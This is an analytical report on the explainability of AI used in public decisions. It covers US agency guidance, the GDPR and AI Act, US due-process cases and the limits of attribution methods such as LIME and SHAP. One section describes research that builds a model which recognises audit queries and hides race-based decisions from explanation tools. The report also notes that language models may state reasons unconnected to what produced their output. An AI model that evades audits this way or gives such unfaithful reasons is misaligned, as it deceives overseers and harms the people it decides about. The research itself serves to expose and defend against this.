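A disability claim is harder to test this way. Medical records and personal statements are free text, so an auditor has no fixed list of facts to switch on and off and has to guess what might matter. Caruana (2017) raised the same difficulty in another talk, noting that even if someone removes the asthma problem from a neural network, it may contain other bad patterns that the readable rules missed. Examining the model's workings is attractive because it might reveal a pattern nobody had thought to test for.

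The premises therefore justify a broader conclusion than the one in the guidelines, namely that someone must be able to find out what a system bases its outputs on without relying on the explanations it gives its users. For a system with a few dozen named inputs, a readable model or experiments on the inputs may well be enough.

### What the documents ask, and of whom

Under the intelligence framework, everyone who buys, builds, uses or manages AI in the agencies is to decide what level of explainability or interpretability a system's purpose requires. If an outside supplier built the system, they are also to decide how to ensure that level.

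*NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Mclarney, Gawdiak et al., 2021) sets out six principles and a list of questions for practitioners. One principle is that NASA's AI must be "explainable and transparent". In NASA's summary, this covers logs, decision records, openness about data collection, and predictability. Most of these are closer to transparency than to interpretation. Logs and decision records, for example, help to reconstruct what a system did, but they do not show how it computed the result.

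Stall and colleagues ask more of individual researchers. Researchers should design an explainable model from the start, to give insight into how its inputs relate to its outputs. Besides the high-level explanation, they should write a low-level one for scientists, covering the model's assumptions and parameters, how it uses the data, and how changes in the data may affect the output. They should also check that their results hold when training starts from different random values. Together, these duties come close to requiring both explanation and interpretation. However, Stall and colleagues concede that researchers can document the steps of the process but not the computation that results. Their ten-point code of conduct for researchers does not mention explainability or interpretability.

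NSF NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, plans to evaluate models on criteria that include physical plausibility, interpretability and "scientific explainability" as well as accuracy. It also wants to establish when and why scientists should have confidence in a model's outputs. It advises researchers to match interpretability to the task and to use traditional methods where they are more appropriate. By that advice, a forecaster who needs to predict tonight where a storm will make landfall could accept a less interpretable model than a researcher who wants to learn how storms move.

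*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the U.S. Geological Survey* warns that the logic of AI tools can be difficult to "explain and correct". The bureau already has policies for publishing model code and outputs, but it expects opaque models to make it harder to earn stakeholders' trust. It suggests screening models for flaws and using explainable AI alongside its existing peer review. Ease of correction also mattered in the pneumonia case, where the team preferred logistic regression partly because it could see which weight to change.

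The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for investment in research to achieve "breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness. The plan acknowledges that how the most advanced systems work internally is poorly understood (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* traces the call for investment to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. The plan recommends a programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's centre for AI standards.

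That programme is AI Forge, which DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) describes as university-led foundational research for national security that companies are not already doing. NSF's *AI Forge* lists AI that is "understandable to its operators" as one aim, so the programme's goals include something like explanation as well as interpretation. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reports that in August 2026 the programme's research forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The forum divides its interpretability research into predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them.

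NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework carries a notice that it is being revised. Under the Action Plan, NIST must remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instructions don't cover explainability or interpretability, although NIST could change that wording too. NIST issued a concept note for a supplement on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but it does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December.

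Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The next day, NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, which dates from 2017, still listed the framework under its old name.

| Source | Whom it addresses | Force | Status |
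|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community | Staff of intelligence agencies | Ethics guide | Version 1.0, June 2020 |
| Mclarney and colleagues (NASA) | NASA practitioners | Guidance, although it uses "must" | Published April 2021; no revision announced on NASA's page |
| Stall and colleagues (AGU) | Researchers and scholarly organisations | Community principles that supplement AGU's ethics policy | Published April 2023, with regular reviews promised |
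| NSF NCAR | Its own scientists and the wider research community | Institutional priorities and recommendations | Plans for future work |
| USGS | The bureau itself | Steps the bureau "can" take | Current strategy |
| White House | Federal research agencies | Policy direction, with no interpretability duty for systems in use | AI Forge under way |
| NIST | Any organisation | Voluntary | Under revision |

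None of these documents by itself gives a refused claimant a right to an explanation. The U.S. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which accompany the framework, do not modify or supersede existing law or policy. The director of national intelligence approved both documents, but the director's office now keeps its page on the principles in a web archive that it no longer updates.

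### "To the extent practicable"

The intelligence framework recommends explainable and understandable methods only "to the extent practicable". This qualification favours the least transparent systems, because the harder a model is to explain, the less explanation is practicable. An agency that buys a completely opaque model can claim to have done everything it could. By contrast, the framework requires accuracy testing for every system before deployment.

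The framework also sets no required level of "explainability or interpretability", so staff have to decide for themselves what they need. The section's heading names both properties, but the "or" means an office could answer the question by providing only one. An inspector would therefore have trouble identifying a violation.

The best reply is that the framework was not meant to be a rule. It describes itself as a guide to judgment and documentation, "not a checklist". AFCEA, a professional association for defence and intelligence technology, noted that it poses many of the challenges as questions for the people who buy and manage AI. Reviewers can examine the written answers. If the disability agency adopted these questions, it would have to record, before signing a contract, how it would get an explanation from its supplier's model and what minimum information it needed to approve the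 model. It would also have to name the person who would investigate complaints and state whether that person could stop the system.

The pneumonia project shows that such questions can be enough. Caruana and colleagues mention no regulation that forced the team to reject its most accurate models. The team asked what else the networks might have learned, could not answer, and chose a different model. But the team wanted to avoid harming patients and was free to give up some accuracy. An agency with a large backlog and a signed contract might write "not practicable" and continue, and the framework specifies no consequence for a poor answer.

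Questions therefore help a reviewer who has the authority to reject a system, but do little to restrain an agency that intends to use it regardless. Procurement could add some enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the federal government should prioritise interpretable AI when buying systems, especially for high-stakes uses. A contract can define its terms and set a test. For example, the disability agency could require its supplier to show, for a sample of refused claims, that correcting the stated reason changes the queue, and withhold payment if it does not.

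## The reasons public bodies owe to the people they decide about

Legislation and court rulings often oblige public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whereas voluntary guidelines leave an agency largely free to decide how much to tell a refused claimant. "Reasons" can mean either a justification, which sets out the rule and the facts that support a decision, or a causal explanation, which describes what produced it.

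Suppose the disability agency pays a benefit only for conditions that have lasted at least 12 months, and a claimant's records cover seven. That is enough to justify a refusal. The model may have put her claim in the "likely to fail" queue because of the seven months, or because her personal statement was short. A letter that cites the seven months gives a sound justification either way, but it explains the model's output only if the model put the claim in that queue because of the seven months.

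A lawyer can check the justification for a decision by reading the rule and the file, but checking the causal explanation requires evidence about the model, such as its output when rerun with five more months of records. An agency therefore needs to know which one the law requires.

### A €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, and a benefits agency would normally rely on the last. All three exceptions require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to obtain human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the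 decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks must also receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a note on the case, remarks that her credit score was good. According to the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, the Austrian data protection authority granted her request for information about the logic of the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet challenged that decision. An Austrian court then found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her enough information.

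A court in Vienna had to enforce that decision and was unsure what the company must hand over. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the court thought CK should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and certain concrete values.

According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm CMS notes that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, and that the explanation has to enable people to challenge the decision. The court suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed if her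 personal data had been different.

Following this suggestion would give the rental applicant rejected by a logistic regression more than the formula itself. Solving the equation for the program's threshold shows that the program would have accepted her with a year and a half of rental history instead of none, or with an income of 5.4 times the rent instead of three times. She could act on either statement. Both are causal claims about the program, and the landlord could not derive them from a letting policy that said only that applicants must be reliable.

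The ruling therefore requires an explanation of what caused the score, but not an account of every calculation. A plausible reason that played no part in the score would not describe the principles "actually applied".

Trade secrets do not remove the duty. A company that thinks the information would reveal a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that national law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. These rules do not help an agency whose supplier cannot explain its own model. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), a guide by practising lawyers, concludes that the GDPR does not necessarily require a fully interpretable model, but that an organisation cannot comply if it is unable to explain how it reached a decision. An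 agency could sometimes work out an explanation by changing facts in a file and rerunning the model to see how the result changes.

In the benefits case, the agency might say that Article 22 does not apply because a caseworker signs the letter. Evans and colleagues report that regulators count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. They also describe an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a score can be the automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. If caseworkers nearly always follow the queue, a claimant could argue that the queue is the real decision. The analogy with SCHUFA is imperfect, since the caseworkers are the agency's own staff, not a third party.

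### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids that argument, because its right to an explanation does not depend on full automation. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission, covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

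An agency must give a causal account of the system's role, but it could probably describe the "main elements of the decision" by giving a justification. The article therefore requires less explanation of the model's logic than the Court of Justice found the GDPR to require. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the argument that the article "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right for this reason.

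The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 13 is meant to ensure that the provider, which develops the system, supplies what the deployer needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". "Interpret" here means to make sense of an output, which is close to NIST's usage. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such capabilities could leave this last item out, but would still have to meet the general transparency requirement.

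In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, Article 13 now applies from 2 August 2028. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

It is less clear whether a claimant can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A claimant could argue that Article 86 applies because Annex III already lists benefits systems. The agency could answer that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply. It could also cite the transitional rule in the amending regulation, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only after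 their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused claimant in the EU has a stronger case under the GDPR.

### Reasons and due process in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but federal agencies have older duties that apply whatever tools they use. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged a decision on the grounds the agency itself gave, and agency lawyers cannot defend it later on different grounds.

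These rules mostly require a justification, but *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that they can also require the stated justification to be the real one. The Secretary of Commerce said that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could support adding the question, but it upheld the order sending the decision back to the agency because the stated reason was contrived. The record showed that he had decided first and looked for a reason afterwards.

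The Constitution adds due process, the guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. It did not require a hearing before benefits stopped, partly because the agency already told recipients its reasons, summarised the evidence and let them reply. The court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit.

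In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a court applied due process to an algorithm. The school district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test scores had grown compared with expectations, and low-rated teachers could lose their jobs. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with secret software. Teachers could not recalculate their ratings, and the district did not check them. The district told teachers it would not correct an individual rating because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's rating.

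The federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct. He rejected their argument that the ratings were too irrational to be constitutional. In his view, SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the ratings to dismiss people. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, so it does not bind other courts.

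The district had a complete justification, since its policy penalised low ratings and these teachers had low ratings. But a program had produced the ratings, and nobody could confirm them without knowing how it had done so. CK was in the same position with her credit assessment. When a decision relies on a model's output as a fact, anyone checking the justification also needs to check the model.

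The disability agency's letters cite medical records, which claimants can verify, and never give the model's rating as a reason. The agency would face the same objection if its letters told claimants that a system had rated their claims "likely to fail". The main obstacle in Houston was secrecy, which disclosure could have removed, but disclosure would not solve the problem with a language model.

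### Federal policy on AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, addressed AI directly in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agencies had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denied benefit | The minimum practices include no such duty |
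| Explanation | Agencies had to follow any existing duty to explain, but there was no new one | The minimum practices include no such duty |
| Human review and appeal | Agencies had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |

The main protection lost when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 was notice. A claimant can now have access to human review of an AI-enabled decision without anyone telling her that AI was involved. M-24-10 only referred to duties to explain that other laws had created, and those laws still apply. Neither memorandum gave the public rights enforceable in court.

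M-25-21 requires certain practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects, including on access to critical government services. The required practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitoring and staff training. An agency without access to a supplier's model must test it in other ways, such as sending it queries and observing the outputs. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

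The disability agency could argue that its queue is only an aid and that the caseworker's reading is the principal basis for each decision. OMB anticipated part of this argument by allowing a system to count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But AI can also be part of a process without being a principal basis for its outcome. Records of how often caseworkers depart from the queue would be good evidence of whether it is a principal basis for the agency's decisions.

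### Rules written with AI

Agencies also owe reasons to the public at large when they make or repeal regulations, and their use of AI to do this became controversial in 2026. ProPublica reported in January that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported increasing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions "harder to explain and defend" as the Trump administration pursued deregulation.

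Unlike a benefits decision, a general rule doesn't give anyone a right to an individual hearing, but the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and state the rule's basis and purpose. If a model summarised 50,000 comments and left out a serious objection, the agency might never answer it, and a court could send the rule back without anyone examining the model. If a model wrote plausible reasons for a repeal that officials had already decided on, the problem would be harder to catch, because challengers would need evidence, like that in the census case, that the stated reasons weren't the real ones.

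Using AI to draft the reasons for a decision is not unlawful in itself. Officials have long relied on staff and contractors to write for them. But officials remain responsible for the reasons they adopt, so they need to consider them before signing.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute, binds most federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Under the version amended in 2023, when such a system helps deny someone a benefit, the department must give that person a plain-language explanation of the system's role, the data, the criteria and operations applied to the data, and the output. It must separately justify the decision, including the principal factors that led to it. A department that sent only the rule and the facts would not comply.

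The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU and then loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Evans and colleagues, the Act lifts the default ban on solely automated decisions, except where they use especially sensitive data. People keep their rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision, and the Act adds a right to make representations. As of August 2025, the government planned to bring these provisions into force around the end of the year. Health records count as especially sensitive, so the change does little to help an agency automate disability claims.

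### What a refusal letter would contain

Each US benefits programme has its own rules on notices. The veterans' benefits statute is among the most detailed, and its list of requirements can be combined with the EU and Canadian duties to make a model letter for the disability agency.

| Content | Main source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The issue, the rule and each condition the claim failed | US veterans' statute | "The benefit requires 12 months of illness, and your records show seven." |
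| The evidence considered, and findings in the claimant's favour | US veterans' statute | "We accept that your condition prevents you from working." |
| How to see the evidence, and what would satisfy the rule | US veterans' statute | "Records for five more months would meet this condition." |
| How to seek review | US veterans' statute; due process | "You can ask a different official to review this decision." |
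| The part that AI played | AI Act, Article 86; Canadian directive | "A language model sorted your claim and drafted this letter. A caseworker decided it." |
| Which data the system used and how | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), for automated decisions; Canadian directive | "With those records, the system would have rated your claim likely to succeed." |

In the EU, the agency could supply the explanation under Article 86 and the information under Article 15(1)(h) only when a claimant asks. A US agency could meet the requirements in the first four rows without mentioning the model. Meeting them is still harder than it looks, as the VA's deficient letters to veterans' survivors showed.

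The agency would need different evidence for the third and last rows, though they look alike. The law determines whether five more months of records would satisfy the rule. To find out whether those records would have changed the system's rating, an employee would have to run the model with and without them, several times each because chance affects the output. If the records satisfied the rule but the rating stayed the same, the agency would have found a fault in its system.

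### Whether a valid justification is enough

An agency might argue that how the model arrived at its rating does not matter as long as the letter is legally correct. If the rule requires 12 months of illness and the claimant has been ill for seven, she is not entitled to the benefit. A causal explanation of the rating would not change that outcome, and she would learn more from a clear statement of the requirement she does not meet.

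This argument works when the rule and a complete file permit only one answer, but many disability claims permit more than one. Suppose a claim depends on whether the claimant's pain is severe enough to prevent regular work, and two doctors disagree. A careful official could grant or refuse the claim and write sound reasons for either decision. If the official refuses, those reasons show that the refusal was permissible, but not why the official refused the claim instead of granting it.

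A model's ratings could depend on something unlawful. If the model gave lower ratings to claimants who wrote in poor English, each refusal letter might still cite real medical evidence and survive a review. Someone would find the pattern only by comparing similar claims, or by rewriting the statements and running the model again. The intelligence agencies' warning about inappropriate criteria applies even if every letter is valid.

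The model can also affect the file that supports the justification. A caseworker who sees "likely to fail" may not ask a hospital for missing records. If the claim then fails for lack of evidence, the letter describes the file correctly, but the records are missing partly because of the model's rating.

Another objection is that reasons supplied after a decision defeat the purpose of review. A language model asked to defend a refusal can find grounds for it in most medical files, and its stated reasons may not match what determined its answer. A claimant may then appeal against the reason in the letter, send in the missing records, and receive a second refusal with a new reason. The *Chenery* rule stops agency lawyers from defending a decision in court with new reasons, but it offers less protection when the original letter already contains reasons made up after the decision.

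Defenders of such systems can reply that human officials also partly reconstruct their reasons. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Courts also rarely examine whether officials' stated reasons were their real ones. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and later courts have usually required strong evidence of bad faith before allowing such questioning.

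The reply shows that the law does not require perfect self-knowledge from anyone, and it would be unreasonable to require it only where a machine is involved. It also supports a caseworker who reads the file afresh, reaches her own view and writes her own reasons, though not one who signs a draft she has barely read. When the caseworker reaches her own view, the decision is hers, and how the model reached its rating matters much less.

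The courts' reasons for restraint also do not apply to software. *Morgan* rests on respect for the independence of officials, who take responsibility for their decisions, and a language model does not have that status. Officials are also hard to test, because a caseworker cannot forget a claim and decide it again with one fact changed. The agency can run this test on its model if it has kept the file and can still run the same version.

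## Attribution methods and whether they describe the model

Attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how far it pushed the output up or down. They compute these scores by rerunning the model many times with altered inputs, or by using calculations in place of those reruns. A caseworker might see the scores as a list of weighted facts or as highlighted words in a medical record. Researchers have spent about a decade testing whether such results actually describe the model.

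### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn researchers against confusing how convincing an explanation is (its plausibility) with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (its faithfulness). They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees one beside a prediction of reoffending will mistake it for the model's reasons.

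Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

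Researchers still confuse faithfulness with plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* compared three attribution methods on a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. It rated one, Integrated Gradients, high on faithfulness after finding that the method picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A person would pick the same words, so this is evidence of plausibility.

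Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. For a text, the software makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the black box on each. It then looks for a short weighted sum of words, $g$, that comes close to the black box's outputs, $f$, by minimising

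$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $\pi_x(z)$ is its similarity to the original text $x$, so copies with fewer words removed count more. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. LIME only needs to run the black box, so it also works on closed models.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages by subject, Christianity or atheism, and classified 94 percent of unseen messages correctly. For one message, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, testing on more of the same data had not revealed the problem, but even an imperfect explanation can expose a fault of this kind.

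LIME can fail when the black box is so irregular that no weighted sum describes it even near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate how well the sum fits and show the estimate to the user.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point for their method, SHAP. Game theory has a rule, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the facts about a case, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. The score of fact $i$ is

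$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all the facts and $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the facts in $S$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output at the moment when fact $i$ appears.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to split a model's output into a sum of scores for its inputs that has three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing inputs score zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one of these properties.

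The formula requires a lot of computation. With 46 facts, as in the pneumonia records, there are $2^{46}$, or about 70 trillion, sets $S$, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. The software must also define what it means for a fact to be unknown, because most models cannot run with missing input. It usually fills the gap with values from other cases, often as if the facts were independent, and can therefore run the model on unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant woman of 85. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, finds none that is free of such assumptions. It concludes that a study which reports scores without stating its assumptions "has reported an underdetermined quantity".

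### Two systems with the same explanation

Even exact Shapley values can omit information a claimant needs. Suppose two systems score the risk that a claim will fail, using only whether treatment records are missing (A) and whether the work history has gaps (B).

| Facts present | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 30 | 50 |
| B only | 20 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

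For a claimant with both problems, there are two orders in which to reveal the facts. In system one, A adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, and B adds 10 or 50:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(20+60)=40,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(10+50)=30$$

In system two, A adds 40 points and B adds 30, whichever is added first. Their Shapley values are therefore 40 and 30 again, and the claimant gets the same explanation from both systems.

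Suppose that scores of 35 or more go to the "likely to fail" queue, and that she sends in the missing treatment records. System one's score drops by 60, to 20, and her claim leaves the queue. System two's score drops by 40, to 40, and her claim stays. System two simply adds points for each problem, whereas in system one the two problems together add 40 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley value splits that surplus equally between the two problems, so the attributions don't show it.

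A report that included the size of the fitting error could reveal the difference between the two systems. If someone fits a LIME-style sum to the four combinations, with equal weight on each, A and B get 40 and 30 in both systems. The sum reproduces system two exactly but misses every score in system one by 10 points, so a reader who saw the error would know that something was missing. For this claimant, running the system once without A would be simpler.

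### Scrambled networks

Attribution methods for images usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

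Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the network's parameters were randomized. So did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random parameters. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Randomizing the parameters scrambled the signs of its scores, but the outline of a bird remained visible, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

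*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to score each patch of an image, and the maps changed as they should. A map that passes depends on the network but may still be inaccurate.

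### A model built to deceive

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked whether a dishonest supplier could hide a discriminatory model from an auditor who used these methods. LIME and SHAP both query a model with artificial inputs, and these tend to look odd. LIME's version for tables adds random noise to each value, which can give a defendant a fractional number of previous convictions. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and built a model with two parts:

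$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first part, $f$, made decisions based only on race or gender, and the second, $\psi$, used a harmless feature. The trick is the same as in a car that runs cleanly only when its software detects an emissions test.

They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime figures for 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applications. In the Florida data, the model built to fool LIME made the same decision as the undisguised racist model for every defendant in the test set, yet LIME ranked the harmless feature first every time. SHAP was harder to fool. A model built against it removed race from first place for 84 percent of defendants, or 67 percent when $\psi$ used two harmless features. It agreed with the racist model in 91 percent of cases.

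Later researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Most suppliers are presumably honest, but the experiment matters for their models too, because LIME and SHAP scores partly describe how a model handles inputs that it will never receive in use. An auditor can reduce the problem by testing with realistic files, such as real claims with one document added or removed.

### What the scores cannot reveal

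*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem in the two-factor example extends to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each fact's score depends only on its own effect.

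The idea is easiest to see with one input, say income. Completeness then fixes the score as the output for this applicant minus the average output for the comparison group. One model's output might rise with income around her level and another's might fall, while both give her the same output and have the same average, because they differ in how they treat people far from her. The score is identical, so nobody can use it to tell her whether a higher income would help. For models flexible enough to take such shapes, as neural networks are, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any test based on the score alone satisfies

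$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting that an effect is absent. A coin toss does equally well on both measures.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They checked how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

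They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. A public body often needs far fewer runs. A few reruns would give CK the comparison the Court of Justice suggested.

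Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when facts are correlated, no ranking of them for a single model can be faithful, complete and stable under retraining. The feature that SHAP ranked first changed in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. If illness and unemployment usually occur together in an agency's files, one version of its model may rely more on illness and the next more on unemployment. Two similar claimants could then receive different main reasons a month apart, even if each explanation is faithful to its model. Averaging over many models gives a more stable ranking but leaves correlated facts tied.

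### A climate problem with a known answer

None of these tests compares an explanation with the truth, because nobody knows the true attribution for a real network. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got round this by inventing a climate. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and calculated a regional climate variable from every map as

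$$y=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

The researchers chose each $C_i$, a piecewise linear function, so the true contribution of grid point $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. It accounted for 99 percent of the variation in $y$ on the remaining maps, so any large error in an explanation must come mostly from the attribution method.

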